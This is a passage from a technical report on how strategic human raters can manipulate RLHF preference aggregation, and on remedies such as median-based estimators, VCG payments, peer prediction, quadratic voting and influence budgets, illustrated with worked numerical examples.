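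## Training a system on comparisons from strategic raters

Few people could say how much weight an AI system should give to thoroughness or caution, but most can say which of two answers they prefer. RLHF infers the weights from such comparisons. A rater can therefore misreport their weights only by choosing as someone with different weights would.

### How comparisons become behaviour

Most theory about RLHF uses the Bradley–Terry model of choice. If a rater's reward for one answer exceeds their reward for another by t points, they choose the better answer with probability

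σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

This probability is 50% when the rewards are equal, 73% for a lead of one point and 95% for a lead of three. Developers fit the rewards by maximum likelihood, which means finding the rewards that make the raters' choices most probable. If the reward is a weighted sum of d features, the maximum-likelihood estimate (MLE) is a list of d weights. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the system until its answers score highly.

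Kleine Buening and colleagues credit Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell with observing that standard RLHF implicitly combines raters' preferences by the Borda count. To see why, suppose that each answer has its own reward and every rater compares every pair of answers. At the best fit, each answer's expected number of wins under the model equals its actual number of wins. Answers with higher rewards have more expected wins, so ranking answers by reward gives the same order as ranking them by number of wins, which is their Borda score.

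In the earlier profile of 23 voters, C wins 25 comparisons, B wins 24 and A wins 20. The fitted rewards are about 0.12 for C, 0.06 for B and −0.17 for A, so a system that always gives the answer with the highest reward chooses C, although 13 of the 23 voters prefer B to C. As under the Borda count, two of the nine voters with the ranking BCA can make B win by claiming to prefer A to C.

### What one dishonest rater can do

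Kleine Buening and colleagues use a model of misreporting in which each of n raters receives a fixed set of s comparisons. Honest raters make noisy choices that follow the Bradley–Terry model with their true weights. Dishonest raters pick a false list of weights and choose as a person with those weights would. The model doesn't let them answer honestly and then flip selected answers, because that would mix lying with correcting accidental errors. They can still exaggerate their true weights, which makes their answers more consistent. A rater who triples all their weights chooses an answer with a one-point lead under their true weights 95% of the time instead of 73%.

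One method, Pessimistic Social Welfare, estimates each rater's weights separately, adds them up and picks the behaviour with the highest total, with an allowance for estimation error. It can fail badly when one rater claims to care about a feature that matters to nobody. Suppose there are eleven raters and three features. Rater 1 cares only about the second feature, with a weight of 1. The other ten care only about the first, with a weight of 0.1 each. The system can choose option a, with features (0.99, 0, 0), or option b, with features (0, 0.1, 0.995).

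| | Total weights | Score of a | Score of b | Winner | True welfare (sum) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All honest | (1, 1, 0) | 0.99 | 0.1 | a | 0.99 |
| Rater 1 claims (0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 1) | 0.99 | 0.995 | b | 0.1 |

Rater 1 gains 0.1 and the others together lose 0.99. The 0.1 can be made arbitrarily small, so the lie can destroy practically all the welfare. In the 2025 NeurIPS conference version of their paper, Kleine Buening and colleagues conclude that a single strategic rater can cause arbitrarily large misalignment with welfare.

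The example relies on the other ten raters having weak preferences. If each of them had a weight of 1, option a would score 9.9 and the lie would fail. A designer could therefore block this lie by rescaling every rater's weights to the same length. Rescaling wouldn't block every lie, though. In the two-voter example at the start of this report, voter 1's false report of (1, −1) still makes option b win after rescaling, by 0.53 to 0.5.

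Methods that protect minorities can be manipulated too, because any rule that gives extra help to the worst-off gives raters a reason to pretend to be worst-off. MaxMin-RLHF, for example, chooses the behaviour that is best for the worst-off rater. Kleine Buening and colleagues keep the two options from the two-voter example, (1/2, 1/2) and (3/4, 0), but give the raters weights of (1, 0) and (1/2, 1/2). If both raters are honest, the method picks the first option, which is worth 1/2 to each. If rater 1 claims weights of (1, −1), the first option appears to be worth nothing to them, so the method picks the second. This raises rater 1's utility to 3/4 and lowers rater 2's to 3/8.

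### The price of exact truthfulness

The limit of 1/n on the welfare that a strategyproof training method can guarantee follows from Gibbard's theorems. Kleine Buening and colleagues translate training into an election, then choose utilities that make each kind of strategyproof rule perform badly. Every rater values their favourite option at 1, their second choice at just under 1 and everything else at almost 0.

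A dictatorship fails when the dictator's second choice is everybody else's favourite. The dictator's favourite then gives a total welfare of about 1, while the second choice would give almost n. A rule that only picks from two fixed options fails when all raters agree and rank those two near the bottom, since welfare is then close to 0.

A strategyproof lottery can mix rules of both kinds, so a single profile must give low welfare across the whole mixture. Suppose each of n raters has a different favourite, and there are K possible compromises. A rule with two possible results can cover at most two compromises, so such rules together give some compromise a probability of at most 2/K. Let that compromise be everyone's second choice. The dictators pick their own favourites, each worth about 1 in total, while the compromise is worth about n. With 100 raters and 10,000 possible compromises, the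 lottery's expected welfare is at most about 1.02, compared with almost 100 for the compromise.

Random dictatorship achieves the limit if no utility is negative. The lottery draws each rater with probability 1/n, and the drawn rater gets at least as much utility as they would from the outcome with the highest total welfare. Summing over all raters, expected welfare is at least 1/n of the highest possible.

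The proof gives each option its own feature, so raters can rank the options in any order. The lottery version also needs a very large number of options. A better rule may exist if a few shared features determine everyone's preferences and the system's feasible behaviours have a convenient shape.

### The Pessimistic Median of MLEs

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose an algorithm that keeps each rater's data separate and combines the results with medians. It has five steps:

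1. For each rater, compute the MLE of the weights from that rater's own s comparisons.
2. Around each estimate, mark out a confidence set that contains every list of weights reasonably consistent with the rater's answers. Its radius is of order √(d/s), and it is narrow in directions that the comparisons tested often and wide in directions they tested rarely.
3. Pick one list of weights from each rater's set and take the median of each weight separately. Collect the medians that result from every possible way of picking.
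4. Give each feasible behaviour the lowest score that any of these medians would assign to it.
5. Choose the behaviour whose lowest score is highest.

Steps 4 and 5 are pessimistic because optimisation tends to favour behaviours whose rewards the estimate happens to exaggerate. Zhu, Jiao and Jordan (2023) showed in *Principled Reinforcement Learning With Human Feedback From Pairwise Or k-wise Comparisons* that a system trained on the MLE can perform poorly even when the MLE converges to the true reward, and that a pessimistic version does better if the data cover the relevant behaviour.

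The pessimism also creates the remaining incentive to lie. Suppose there is one feature, which the system can set anywhere from −1 to 1, and three raters whose estimated weights all have a margin of error of 0.35:

| | Estimate | Confidence set if honest | Set if rater 2 exaggerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 0.4 | 0.05 to 0.75 | 0.05 to 0.75 |
| Rater 2 | 0.3 | −0.05 to 0.65 | 0.65 to 1.35 |
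| Rater 3 | −0.5 | −0.85 to −0.15 | −0.85 to −0.15 |
| **Possible medians** | | **−0.05 to 0.65** | **0.05 to 0.75** |

If everyone answers honestly, the median could be positive or negative, so the algorithm sets the feature to 0 as a precaution. If rater 2 answers as though their weight were 1, every possible median is positive and the algorithm sets the feature to 1. Rater 2's true weight is 0.3, so they gain 0.3 by lying. Such a lie can succeed only when the margin of error leaves the median's sign uncertain, so more comparisons reduce the gain from lying.

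This lie raises welfare from 0 to 0.2, because the three true weights add up to 0.2. Kleine Buening and colleagues argue that exaggeration is harmless more generally. Reversing the sign of a weight can only hurt the rater who does it, so any dominant strategy keeps the true signs and at most exaggerates the sizes of the weights. They prove that the bound on lost welfare for honest raters also holds for raters who play such strategies.

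### Why feasible behaviour must fill a box

The algorithm's guarantees depend on the assumption that the system can set the average level of each feature independently. Each rater then faces a separate majority vote on each feature. With two features, the feasible combinations of averages must fill a rectangle, and with more they must fill a box. The two-voter example violates this assumption. The system can reach averages of (1/2, 1/2) or (3/4, 0), but not (3/4, 1/2). If it could reach (3/4, 1/2), each voter would get the most they could hope for, so neither would have a reason to lie.

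The assumption is more restrictive for some features than for others. A system can probably adjust its formality and use of examples almost independently, but not its thoroughness and brevity. A designer could test the assumption by training several versions of a system towards different combinations of features and checking whether every corner of the box is achievable.

### How much a rater can gain and what the group can lose

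Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with high probability, no rater can gain more than order

κ√(d/s)

by lying, whatever the other raters do. The coverage factor κ is large when a rater's comparisons say little about features that some feasible behaviour would change. If a feature never varies in the comparisons, κ is infinite and the guarantee disappears. Raters can't influence κ, because it depends on the comparisons they receive and not on their answers. A designer can therefore strengthen the guarantee by choosing comparisons that vary every feature. If the other raters are honest, the comparisons need to cover only the behaviour that the algorithm would then choose.

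The loss of average welfare is at most of order

√(d/n) + n√(d/s) × coverage,

where coverage now refers only to the behaviour with the highest welfare. The following figures assume 15 features, each ranging from −1 to 1, and comparisons that vary every feature evenly, which makes both coverage factors √15. They leave out constants and logarithms, so only their growth is informative.

| Raters n | Comparisons per rater s | Gain from lying | Loss from using medians | Loss from estimation |
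|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 1.5 | 0.12 | 1,500 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 150 |
| 1,000 | 22.5 billion | 0.0001 | 0.12 | 0.1 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 1.5 | 0.012 | 150,000 |

If each rater's weight vector has a length of at most 1, nobody's utility can vary by more than about 8, so a bound of 150 guarantees nothing. Participants in OpenAI's survey each supplied the equivalent of only 30 to 120 comparisons. The omitted constant weakens the guarantee further, because it includes a factor that is about 5 when rewards range up to 1 in size and about 150 when they range up to 5. The factor grows because raters with strong preferences answer almost the same way every time, which makes it hard to tell from their answers how strong those preferences are.

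The factor of n in the estimation loss seems to come from the proof, which replaces the raters' estimated weights with their true ones, one rater at a time, and adds up n errors. But if no rater's estimate of a weight is off by more than some amount, the median of that weight can't be off by more than that amount either, however many raters there are. With evenly varied comparisons, this reduces the estimation loss to order d√(d/s). Keeping the loss below 0.1 then takes about 340,000 comparisons per rater instead of 22.5 billion. This requirement no longer grows with the number of raters, but it is still far too many comparisons for a person to make.

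The other term, √(d/n), is more doubtful because it assumes that the median of the raters' weights approaches their average as n grows. This is true if opinions are spread symmetrically around the average, but not in general. Suppose 60% of raters give a feature a weight of 0.2 and 40% give it −1. The median is 0.2, so the algorithm sets the feature to 1, but the average weight is −0.28. Average welfare is then −0.28, whereas setting the feature to −1 would have given +0.28. Adding raters or comparisons doesn't reduce this loss, because the method takes a majority vote on each feature and ignores how strongly the minority feels.

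### Voting on each query

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) avoids the box assumption by considering each decision the system will make. A deployment query is a situation in which the system must choose between two answers. A rater's utility is again a weighted sum of features, averaged over these queries.

For each query, let α be the first answer's features minus the second's, and let p be the probability that the system chooses the first. The system's impact is

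ψ = the average over all queries of α × (p − 1/2).

A system's impact is how much more of each feature it delivers than it would by tossing a coin. A rater's welfare, relative to coin tosses, is the sum of the impact's components, each multiplied by the rater's weight on that feature. Two systems with the same impact are therefore equally good for every rater, even if they answer individual queries differently.

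The possible impacts form a convex set, because each query contributes its α multiplied by some number between −1/2 and 1/2. Finding the behaviour with the highest welfare is a linear optimisation problem over this set. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that exactly one list of model weights produces each impact inside the set, apart from differences that no query tests. A model can approach the impacts on the edge, many of which require it to answer with certainty, by making its weights larger and larger, but it cannot reach them.

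This structure allows many strategyproof rules. The designer can settle each query by a separate vote, using any rule under which an extra vote for an answer never makes that answer less likely, such as majority vote or adopting the vote of a randomly drawn rater. A rater's welfare is a sum over queries, and their vote on one query affects only that term, so they do best by voting honestly on all of them. Gibbard's theorem doesn't rule this out because raters can't have every possible preference over combinations of answers. The argument requires each query to have only two possible answers. A language model can usually give many, and majority voting would then be open to strategic voting again.

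### Turning a lottery into one model

Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a single model can usually provide the same welfare as random dictatorship, which seems to require a separate model for each rater and a random draw for each question. The designer computes the average impact of the draw and then finds the weights that produce it.

Suppose there are three equally common queries, and three raters with weights (1, 1/2), (1, −1/2) and (−1/2, 1). The single model that matches a random draw among them has weights of about (1.145, 1.145):

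| Query | Feature difference α | Raters who prefer the first answer | Random rater chooses it | Single model chooses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 2 of 3 | 67% | 76% |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 2 of 3 | 67% | 76% |
| 3 | (1, 1) | 3 of 3 | 100% | 91% |

The probabilities differ, but each rater's total welfare is the same under both. On the third query, the single model has a 9% chance of choosing an answer that nobody wants, but this is offset because it chooses the majority's answer more often on the other two. Equal welfare on average may not satisfy a designer if the third query concerns something the system must never do.

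Random dictatorship can also do very badly when a few people care much more than the rest. Suppose that on a single query, one of ten raters prefers the first answer by 1 point and the other nine prefer the second by 0.1, so the first answer is better in total by 0.1. Always choosing the first answer gives 0.05 more welfare than coin tossing, but random dictatorship chooses it only 10% of the time, which gives 0.04 less than coin tossing. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that no random dictatorship can guarantee any positive fraction of the best welfare, unless the designer counts only one person's welfare.

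This is consistent with the guarantee of 1/n for random dictatorship because the two results measure welfare from different starting points. If each rater's less preferred answer is worth 0 to them, the first answer has a welfare of 1 and the second 0.9, so random dictatorship achieves 0.91, or 91% of the best. Measured relative to coin tossing, the same lottery has a negative score. Which description is fairer depends on whether the designer regards a random system as a reasonable alternative.

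### The loss on real preferences

To see how much welfare random dictatorship loses in practice, Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated individual weights from four collections of human choices. For language models, they used Community Alignment, a collection of more than 200,000 comparisons by people in five countries. They kept the 2,387 annotators who had made at least 20 comparisons, and they described each answer by 15 features.

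| Choices | Features | Welfare lost | Average gap between majority and minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which patient should get a kidney | 5 | 15.7% | 66 points |
| Which answer a language model should give | 15 | 26.0% | 60 points |
| Who should receive donated food | 7 | 31.0% | 52 points |
| Whom a vehicle should spare in a trolley problem | 20 | 41.8% | 41 points |

The loss is a share of the greatest possible improvement over coin tossing, so for language models random dictatorship keeps about three quarters of it. Random dictatorship loses more where people are more evenly divided. In the kidney and food data, people mostly agree on whether a feature is good or bad and differ over how much it matters, but in the other two datasets they often disagree on whether it is good or bad.

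These losses result from using random dictatorship, and other strategyproof rules may do better. If all raters cared equally about a query, a majority vote would always choose the better answer, while a randomly drawn rater would choose it with probability equal to the majority's share of raters. Majority voting on each query would therefore probably lose less in these datasets, although it could ignore the same minority every time.

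The estimates also depend on comparing how much different people care. The Bradley–Terry model treats consistent answers as a sign of strong preferences, so a careful rater appears to care more than a careless one. Errors in the estimated weights can also make people seem more divided than they are. This second problem is probably most serious for the trolley problems, where the fitted weights predicted only 60% of a person's other choices, compared with 74.5% for language-model answers.

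Under random dictatorship, some annotators still fare worse than they would under coin tossing. Wojtowicz and colleagues also calculate the best behaviour that keeps everyone's welfare above a chosen floor, which in effect gives more weight to people who would otherwise fall below it. This protects honest minorities, but a rater can exploit it by exaggerating how much the result without the floor would hurt them. Raters can exploit MaxMin-RLHF, a closely related method, in the same way.

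### When ordinary pooled training is strategyproof

Wojtowicz and colleagues find that ordinary RLHF, which pools everyone's comparisons without recording who made them, becomes strategyproof under certain conditions. This is surprising, since Kleine Buening and colleagues show that RLHF methods are manipulable and the Borda count is manipulable too. The results are consistent because they concern different methods and different conditions:

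| | Manipulable methods in Kleine Buening and colleagues | Strategyproof case in Wojtowicz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Combining raters | Fits each rater's weights separately, then adds them or helps the worst-off | Fits one list of weights to everyone's choices |
| System's behaviour | Takes the highest-scoring option | Chooses each answer with the probability the fitted model predicts |
| Raters' choices | Noisy, with enough data to recover the weights | Free of noise |
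| Utility | Weighted features of the chosen option | Weighted features averaged over many two-way choices |
| Training and deployment | May involve different options | Same queries, equally often |

The strategyproof case depends on the fact that, at the best fit, α × μ and α × p have the same average over the training queries. Here μ is the share of raters' choices that favour the first answer to a query, and p is the fitted model's probability of choosing that answer. If the system meets the same queries in deployment and uses these probabilities, its impact is the same as if it answered each query by copying a randomly drawn rater. When raters always choose the answer they prefer, this copying procedure is equivalent to a separate vote on each query, so honesty is best. If each rater also has the same share of the comparisons on every query, the procedure is random dictatorship.

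The 23-voter example shows why the system's behaviour matters. The two voters who falsely claimed to prefer A to C lowered C's score, and they gained because the system always gave the highest-scoring answer and therefore chose B over C. If the system instead follows the fitted probabilities and is given all three pairs equally often, the lie still makes B more likely to beat C. But it also makes A more likely to beat C, and the total effect on the liars is the same as if they had only cast two votes for A against C, which leaves them worse off because they prefer C to A.

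Raters again have a reason to lie when labels are noisy. An honest rater who prefers an answer by one point chooses it only 73% of the time, and could help that answer by choosing it every time. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, in this setting, every rater can always gain by exaggerating a little more, so no amount of exaggeration is best. But the possible gain is small. For a preference of t points, it is t × (1 − σ(t)) multiplied by the rater's share of the comparisons, and t × (1 − σ(t)) never exceeds 0.28. If 1,000 raters contribute equally, each can therefore gain at most 0.00028 per query by lying, whatever the others do. The guarantee for the Pessimistic Median of MLEs doesn't improve in this way as the number of raters grows.

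Even if each rater gains little by exaggerating, the collective loss can be large. In the example of ten raters, if everyone answers honestly but with noise, about 50.1% of choices favour the first answer, because the one rater who strongly prefers it chooses much more consistently than the nine who weakly prefer the other. If everyone exaggerates as much as possible, the share falls to 10% and the choices no longer show who cares most. Removing the noise makes RLHF strategyproof by discarding that same information.

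A mismatch between training and deployment is a greater threat because it rewards lying even without noise. Suppose five raters compare pairs of answers that differ only in the first feature and pairs that differ only in the second. For each feature, three of the five want more of it, so the fitted weights are equal. In deployment, the system must choose between an answer with more of the first feature and one with more of the second, and it picks each half the time. One rater wants more of both features but cares more about the first. If this rater claims to dislike the second feature, its fitted weight becomes negative, and the chance that the system picks the rater's preferred answer rises from 50% to 69%.

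Such mismatches are common because users ask questions that developers didn't foresee, and training changes which answers the system produces. Most developers also train the system for high reward with a penalty for departing from its original behaviour, so it probably falls somewhere between always choosing the best-scoring answer and following the fitted probabilities. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption of known deployment queries may fail, and that their guarantees hold only as far as the chosen features capture what people care about.

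A designer can move closer to the strategyproof case by drawing training queries from real use, limiting each rater's share of the comparisons and letting the system's answers vary in proportion to the raters' choices. Proportional answers are reasonable for questions of style, where a 10% minority might get its preferred answer 10% of the time, but unacceptable for dangerous requests, because the system would sometimes fulfil a request that only 10% of raters wanted it to.

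## Paying voters or changing their influence

When a designer adds up reported utilities, payments can remove voters' reason to exaggerate without changing how the designer chooses. This requires voters' utilities to be quasilinear, meaning that voters value each option in money and a dollar is worth the same to them whatever the outcome.

### The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payment

William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves developed the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism in separate papers between 1961 and 1973. Each voter reports what every option is worth to them. The designer picks the option with the highest total and charges each voter for the loss that their report causes the others:

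payment = highest total the others could have had − total the others get.

Nisan, in *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)*, gives a short proof that honesty is best. If option x wins, voter i keeps

uᵢ(x) + the others' reported total for x − the highest total the others could have had.

Voter i's report can't affect the last term. The first two terms add up to the total the designer maximises, but with voter i's true utility in place of the reported one. If voter i is honest, the two totals are the same, so the designer picks the option that gives voter i the highest payoff, and voter i can't gain by lying, whatever the others report.

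In the two-voter example, voter 1 values a at 1/2 and b at 3/4, while voter 2 values a at 1/2 and b at 0:

| Voter 1's report | Winner | Voter 1's utility | Voter 1 pays | Voter 1 keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest: (1, 0) | a | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| False: (1, −1) | b | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

Given voter 2's report, voter 1 effectively faces a price of 0 for a and 1/2 for b. Voter 1 values b only 1/4 more than a, so b isn't worth the extra 1/2.

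Honest voters sometimes have to pay too. Without voter 2, the designer would have picked b, which is worth 1/4 more to voter 1 than a. Voter 2 therefore pays 1/4 and keeps 1/4.

Dobzinski and Nisan, in *Multi-unit auctions*, credit Green and Laffont with a result implying that when a rule always picks the option with the highest total, only VCG payments make honesty a dominant strategy. The designer can still add a charge or rebate to each voter's payment, as long as it doesn't depend on that voter's own report.

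### Which objectives payments can support

Payments work for sums of utilities, but not for most other objectives. Kevin Roberts proved this in 1979. Mishra and Sen (2010), in *Roberts' Theorem with Neutrality*, state the theorem for rules that make no use of chance. Suppose there are at least three options, each of them can win, and a voter's utility for each option may be any number. If some system of payments makes honesty a dominant strategy, the rule must pick the option x with the highest value of

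λ₁u₁(x) + … + λₙuₙ(x) + κ(x).

The weights λ are fixed in advance and nonnegative, and at least one is positive. The term κ(x) is a fixed bonus or penalty for option x. A dictatorship is the special case in which only one weight is positive.

The theorem excludes maximising the utility of the worst-off voter, and a small example shows why. Voter 2 values a at 2 and b at 5. Voter 1 may have either of two sets of utilities:

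| Voter 1's utilities | Lowest utility under a | Lowest utility under b | Designer picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1, b = 0 | 1 | 0 | a |
| a = 10, b = 4 | 2 | 4 | b |

The prices voter 1 faces can depend on voter 2's report and on which option wins, but not otherwise on voter 1's own report. If two reports led to the same winner at different prices, voter 1 would choose the cheaper one. With the first set of utilities, voter 1 will report honestly only if a costs at most 1 more than b. With the second set, voter 1 would pretend to have the first set unless a costs at least 6 more than b, so no prices meet both conditions.

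The scoring formula in *CoVal* has a similar flaw. A person's rating of a criterion shared by sixteen people counts only an eighth as much as their rating of a criterion they wrote themselves. A voter who cares mostly about the shared criterion could rate both honestly and get an option they like less. Payments can't generally correct this, because the formula doesn't give all parts of a voter's utility the same weight.

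The designer can still help disadvantaged groups by giving them larger weights in advance. Doubling a voter's weight halves what they pay for a given loss to others. The designer can also give a fixed bonus to options that protect vulnerable people. But neither the weights nor the bonuses can depend on who claims to be worst off.

The theorem has exceptions. Mishra and Sen give an example of a truthful rule for two voters, three options and utilities between 0 and 1. If voter 1 prefers c to b by at least 0.5 and voter 2 prefers b to c by at least 0.5, the rule picks c, even if b has the higher total. But they prove that a truthful rule must maximise a weighted sum, without bonuses, if it treats all options alike and each voter's utilities can take any values strictly within some range.

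The designer has more freedom when a single number describes each voter's preferences. In Nisan's version, the designer already knows which options count as a win for each voter, and the voter reports only how much winning is worth. Payments can then support maximising the lowest utility. Objectives for AI systems rarely fit this pattern. But utilities based on a few shared features fall between single-number and unrestricted preferences, so Roberts' theorem may not apply to them.

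### Paying for a shared model

*Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applies these payments to groups that share one fine-tuned language model, such as departments of a company or hospitals in a city. Each group reports its size and a reward model that represents its members' preferences. The provider maximises the groups' total expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the initial model. This penalty acts as the fixed term κ in Roberts' formula.

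Without payments, a group can almost always gain by lying. Sun and colleagues prove that if a group values some outputs more than others and gives every output a positive reward, it can gain this way whatever the other groups report. It only has to understate the value of its least favourite output. With payments, reporting both size and preferences honestly is a dominant strategy.

In one of their simulations, three groups with 4, 5 and 3 members care about helpfulness, harmlessness and humour respectively. The first group exaggerates its size:

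| Reported size | Value to the group | Payment | Group keeps | Welfare before payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (true) | 1.05 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 6.94 |
| 8 | 3.54 | 5.37 | −1.83 | 4.68 |
| 12 | 4.00 | 6.51 | −2.51 | 4.00 |

Doubling its reported size reduces what the group keeps by 2.26, exactly as much as it reduces welfare. The simulation tests only simple lies and a limited set of models, but the theorem covers every false report.

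If the provider's version of each reward model is off by at most ε for any output, a group of w members can gain at most 2wε by misreporting its preferences. For a group of five and an ε of 0.01, the limit is 0.1 in total, or 0.02 per member.

Calculating the payments takes a lot of computation, because the provider has to train another model without each group to find out what the others would have had in its absence. With n groups, that means n extra training runs. Sun and colleagues suggest two shortcuts. The provider could compare the final model with checkpoints saved during its training, which requires no extra runs but loses the guarantee of truthfulness, because the group's report influenced those checkpoints. Or it could stop the extra runs early, which keeps the guarantee but may produce negative payments, so that the provider owes a group money.

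### Payments based on comparisons

Most people can't supply a reward model, but they can compare options. In *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism*, Landolt, Maddux and colleagues (2026) describe a planner who asks each participant s comparison questions, estimates that participant's costs from the answers, and uses the estimates to choose an allocation and calculate VCG payments. They assume that costs are a weighted sum of d features and that honest answers follow the Bradley–Terry model.

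If the planner's estimates were perfect, VCG payments would make honesty the best strategy. A liar can therefore gain only from error in the planner's estimate of the liar's own costs. Landolt and colleagues prove that, with high probability, this gain is at most of order d/√s, ignoring logarithmic factors. The planner has to choose informative questions, but it is enough to repeat a set of d(d + 1)/2 different ones, which is 120 questions for 15 features.

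The Pessimistic Median of MLEs has a bound of the same order when comparisons vary every feature evenly. With 15 features and 100 comparisons per voter, both bounds are about 1.5 before constants and logarithms, so payments don't make a short survey reliable. But payments allow the designer to maximise total welfare instead of taking medians, and they don't require the feasible behaviours to fill a box.

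Landolt and colleagues tested the method in a simulated electricity market, where households reduce their heating or cooling when the grid needs it. After 1,000 questions per household, they measured the largest gain from exaggerating costs in any run:

| Exaggeration of each cost parameter | Gain if the planner pays reported costs | Gain under VCG |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| 0.2 | 0.22 | 0.01 |

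The true parameters ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. In a version with repeated rounds, the planner alternates between asking questions and using the answers. It pays the same fee whatever the answer. Over T rounds, the total gain from lying grows at most in proportion to T^(2/3), so the average gain per round shrinks towards zero.

Landolt and colleagues also assume that the planner knows how carefully each participant answers, so it doesn't mistake care for strong preferences. If the planner misjudges how carefully people answer, it will charge or pay them for preferences they don't have.

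### Rewarding accuracy and effort

Some schemes change raters' influence instead of charging them. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) considers an app that asks drivers which of two statements about traffic is right. Each driver reports a probability, and the app trains a language model on a weighted average of the reports. Road sensors later show which statement was right, and the app gives more weight to the drivers who were more accurate.

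Such a scheme can encourage honesty with a suitable penalty for errors. A common choice is the squared difference between the reported probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A driver who thinks there is a 70% chance of congestion expects a penalty of 0.21 if they report 70% and 0.30 if they report 100%.

Hao and Duan prove that their scheme makes honest reporting the best strategy and that its total regret over T rounds is at most of order √T. Regret measures how much worse the app does than if it had known from the start which driver was most accurate. The average regret per round is then at most of order 1/√T. Under the median, or a common method that estimates raters' reliability from their reports, total regret can grow in proportion to T, in which case the average does not shrink to zero. The √T bound also holds for a version of the scheme that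 receives a report from only one driver per round.

The scheme depends on questions whose answers someone can check later. No sensor can show whether an AI system should be more cautious or more helpful. The model also assumes that drivers want influence or payment for its own sake. A voter who instead wants to steer the objective could earn a high weight on checkable questions, then lie about the others with more influence.

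When there is no later truth to check reports against, a designer can use peer prediction, which pays raters according to how well their reports match or predict other raters' reports. Paying only for agreement doesn't work, because raters could all choose whichever answer appears first. One remedy is to subtract the rate at which one rater's answer to a question matches another rater's answer to a different, unrelated question.

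Suppose careful raters agree on 80% of questions and choose the first answer half the time. If the designer pays $1 for agreement on the same question and deducts $1 for agreement on unrelated ones, a careful rater expects $0.80 − $0.50 = $0.30. Raters who always choose the first answer agree every time on both kinds of question, so they earn nothing. Reading the answers is worthwhile if the rater values the effort at less than 30 cents.

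Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan, in *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback* (2025), apply this kind of reasoning to RLHF. In their model, the rater chooses effort and truthfulness separately. They propose a scheme called Acyclic Peer Agreement and three standards it should meet. They hope to prove that it meets them, but do not present this as a result.

Paying for effort doesn't stop raters from wanting to steer the objective, and it may add a new reason to lie. Suppose 80% of raters prefer one style of answer, 20% prefer the opposite, and everyone knows which style the majority prefers. Under the same payment, an honest rater in the minority agrees with a random rater only 20% of the time and expects to lose $0.30 per question, but could expect to earn $0.30 by imitating the majority. Peer prediction is therefore better suited to questions of fact or questions on which people have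 similar tastes.

A modest payment for effort may also work well alongside rules that give each rater little influence. Raters under such rules have little reason to read the answers carefully, and the payment could give them one, as long as it doesn't penalise unusual preferences.

*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* proposes a method for raters who report probabilities. According to its abstract, the method ensures truthful reporting and maximises a social welfare function. It therefore aims to remove the incentive to steer the result, which payments for effort leave in place.

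### Quadratic voting

Quadratic voting lets people buy votes on a choice between two options, with v votes costing v² dollars. Suppose a voter gains u dollars if their side wins, and each vote adds q to that side's chance of winning. The voter's expected gain from buying v votes is quv − v², which is highest at v = qu/2. If q is the same for everyone, each voter buys votes in proportion to how much they care, and the side with the higher total utility wins.

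In the earlier example of one rater with a strong preference and nine with weak opposite ones, the first rater buys 10 votes and the others buy one each. The first rater wins 10 to 9, and this outcome has the higher welfare.

Quadratic voting isn't strategyproof, because the best number of votes to buy depends on how close the voter expects the result to be. Lalley and Weyl proved that the resulting welfare loss disappears as the electorate grows, for a single two-way choice where voters' values are drawn independently from a known distribution. The proof doesn't cover voters who have very different ideas about their chance of being decisive.

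A designer can avoid charging money by giving everyone the same number of credits to spend across several issues. A voter with 100 credits might value winning one issue at 3 and another at 4. If one vote seems to matter equally on both, the voter does best to express these values truthfully by buying 6 votes on the first and 8 on the second, which uses 6² + 8² = 100 credits. If the first issue seems already settled, the voter does better to buy 10 votes on the second.

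Equal credits also give a voter who cares deeply about everything no more influence than one who hardly cares at all. In effect, the designer rescales every voter's list of weights to the same length. As shown earlier, this doesn't block every lie. Quadratic voting works best when issues are separate, but an objective usually involves trade-offs between features.

### A fixed budget of influence across many decisions

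Matthew Jackson and Hugo Sonnenschein showed in 2007 that linking many decisions can replace money. The designer limits how many of the decisions each voter can claim to feel strongly about.

Suppose two voters disagree on 100 decisions. Each voter is equally likely to care strongly or weakly about each decision, and gains 3 from winning if they care strongly and 1 if they care weakly. The designer follows whoever reports the stronger preference and tosses a coin if the reports match. If voters can claim to care strongly as often as they like, both always do, so every decision is made by coin toss and expected welfare is 2 per decision. Honest reports would raise it to 2.5.

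A designer can require each voter to report a strong preference in exactly 50 of 100 decisions. Each such report raises the voter's chance of winning that decision by 1/2, which is worth 1.5 if they care strongly and 0.5 if they care weakly. Voters therefore do best to use these reports on decisions they care strongly about. Someone who cares strongly about 53 decisions has to misreport three of them. On average, the quota forces about 4 false reports in 100 decisions, but only about 40 in 10,000 if it grows in proportion.

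Jackson and Sonnenschein proved that, as the number of decisions grows, voters become approximately truthful and the results approach those the designer wanted. The proof has several conditions:

- The designer's intended rule is efficient, so no alternative would be better for everyone.
- A voter's total utility is the sum of their utilities from the separate decisions.
- Preferences are independent across voters and decisions.
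- The designer knows how often voters have each kind of preference, and so can set the right limit.

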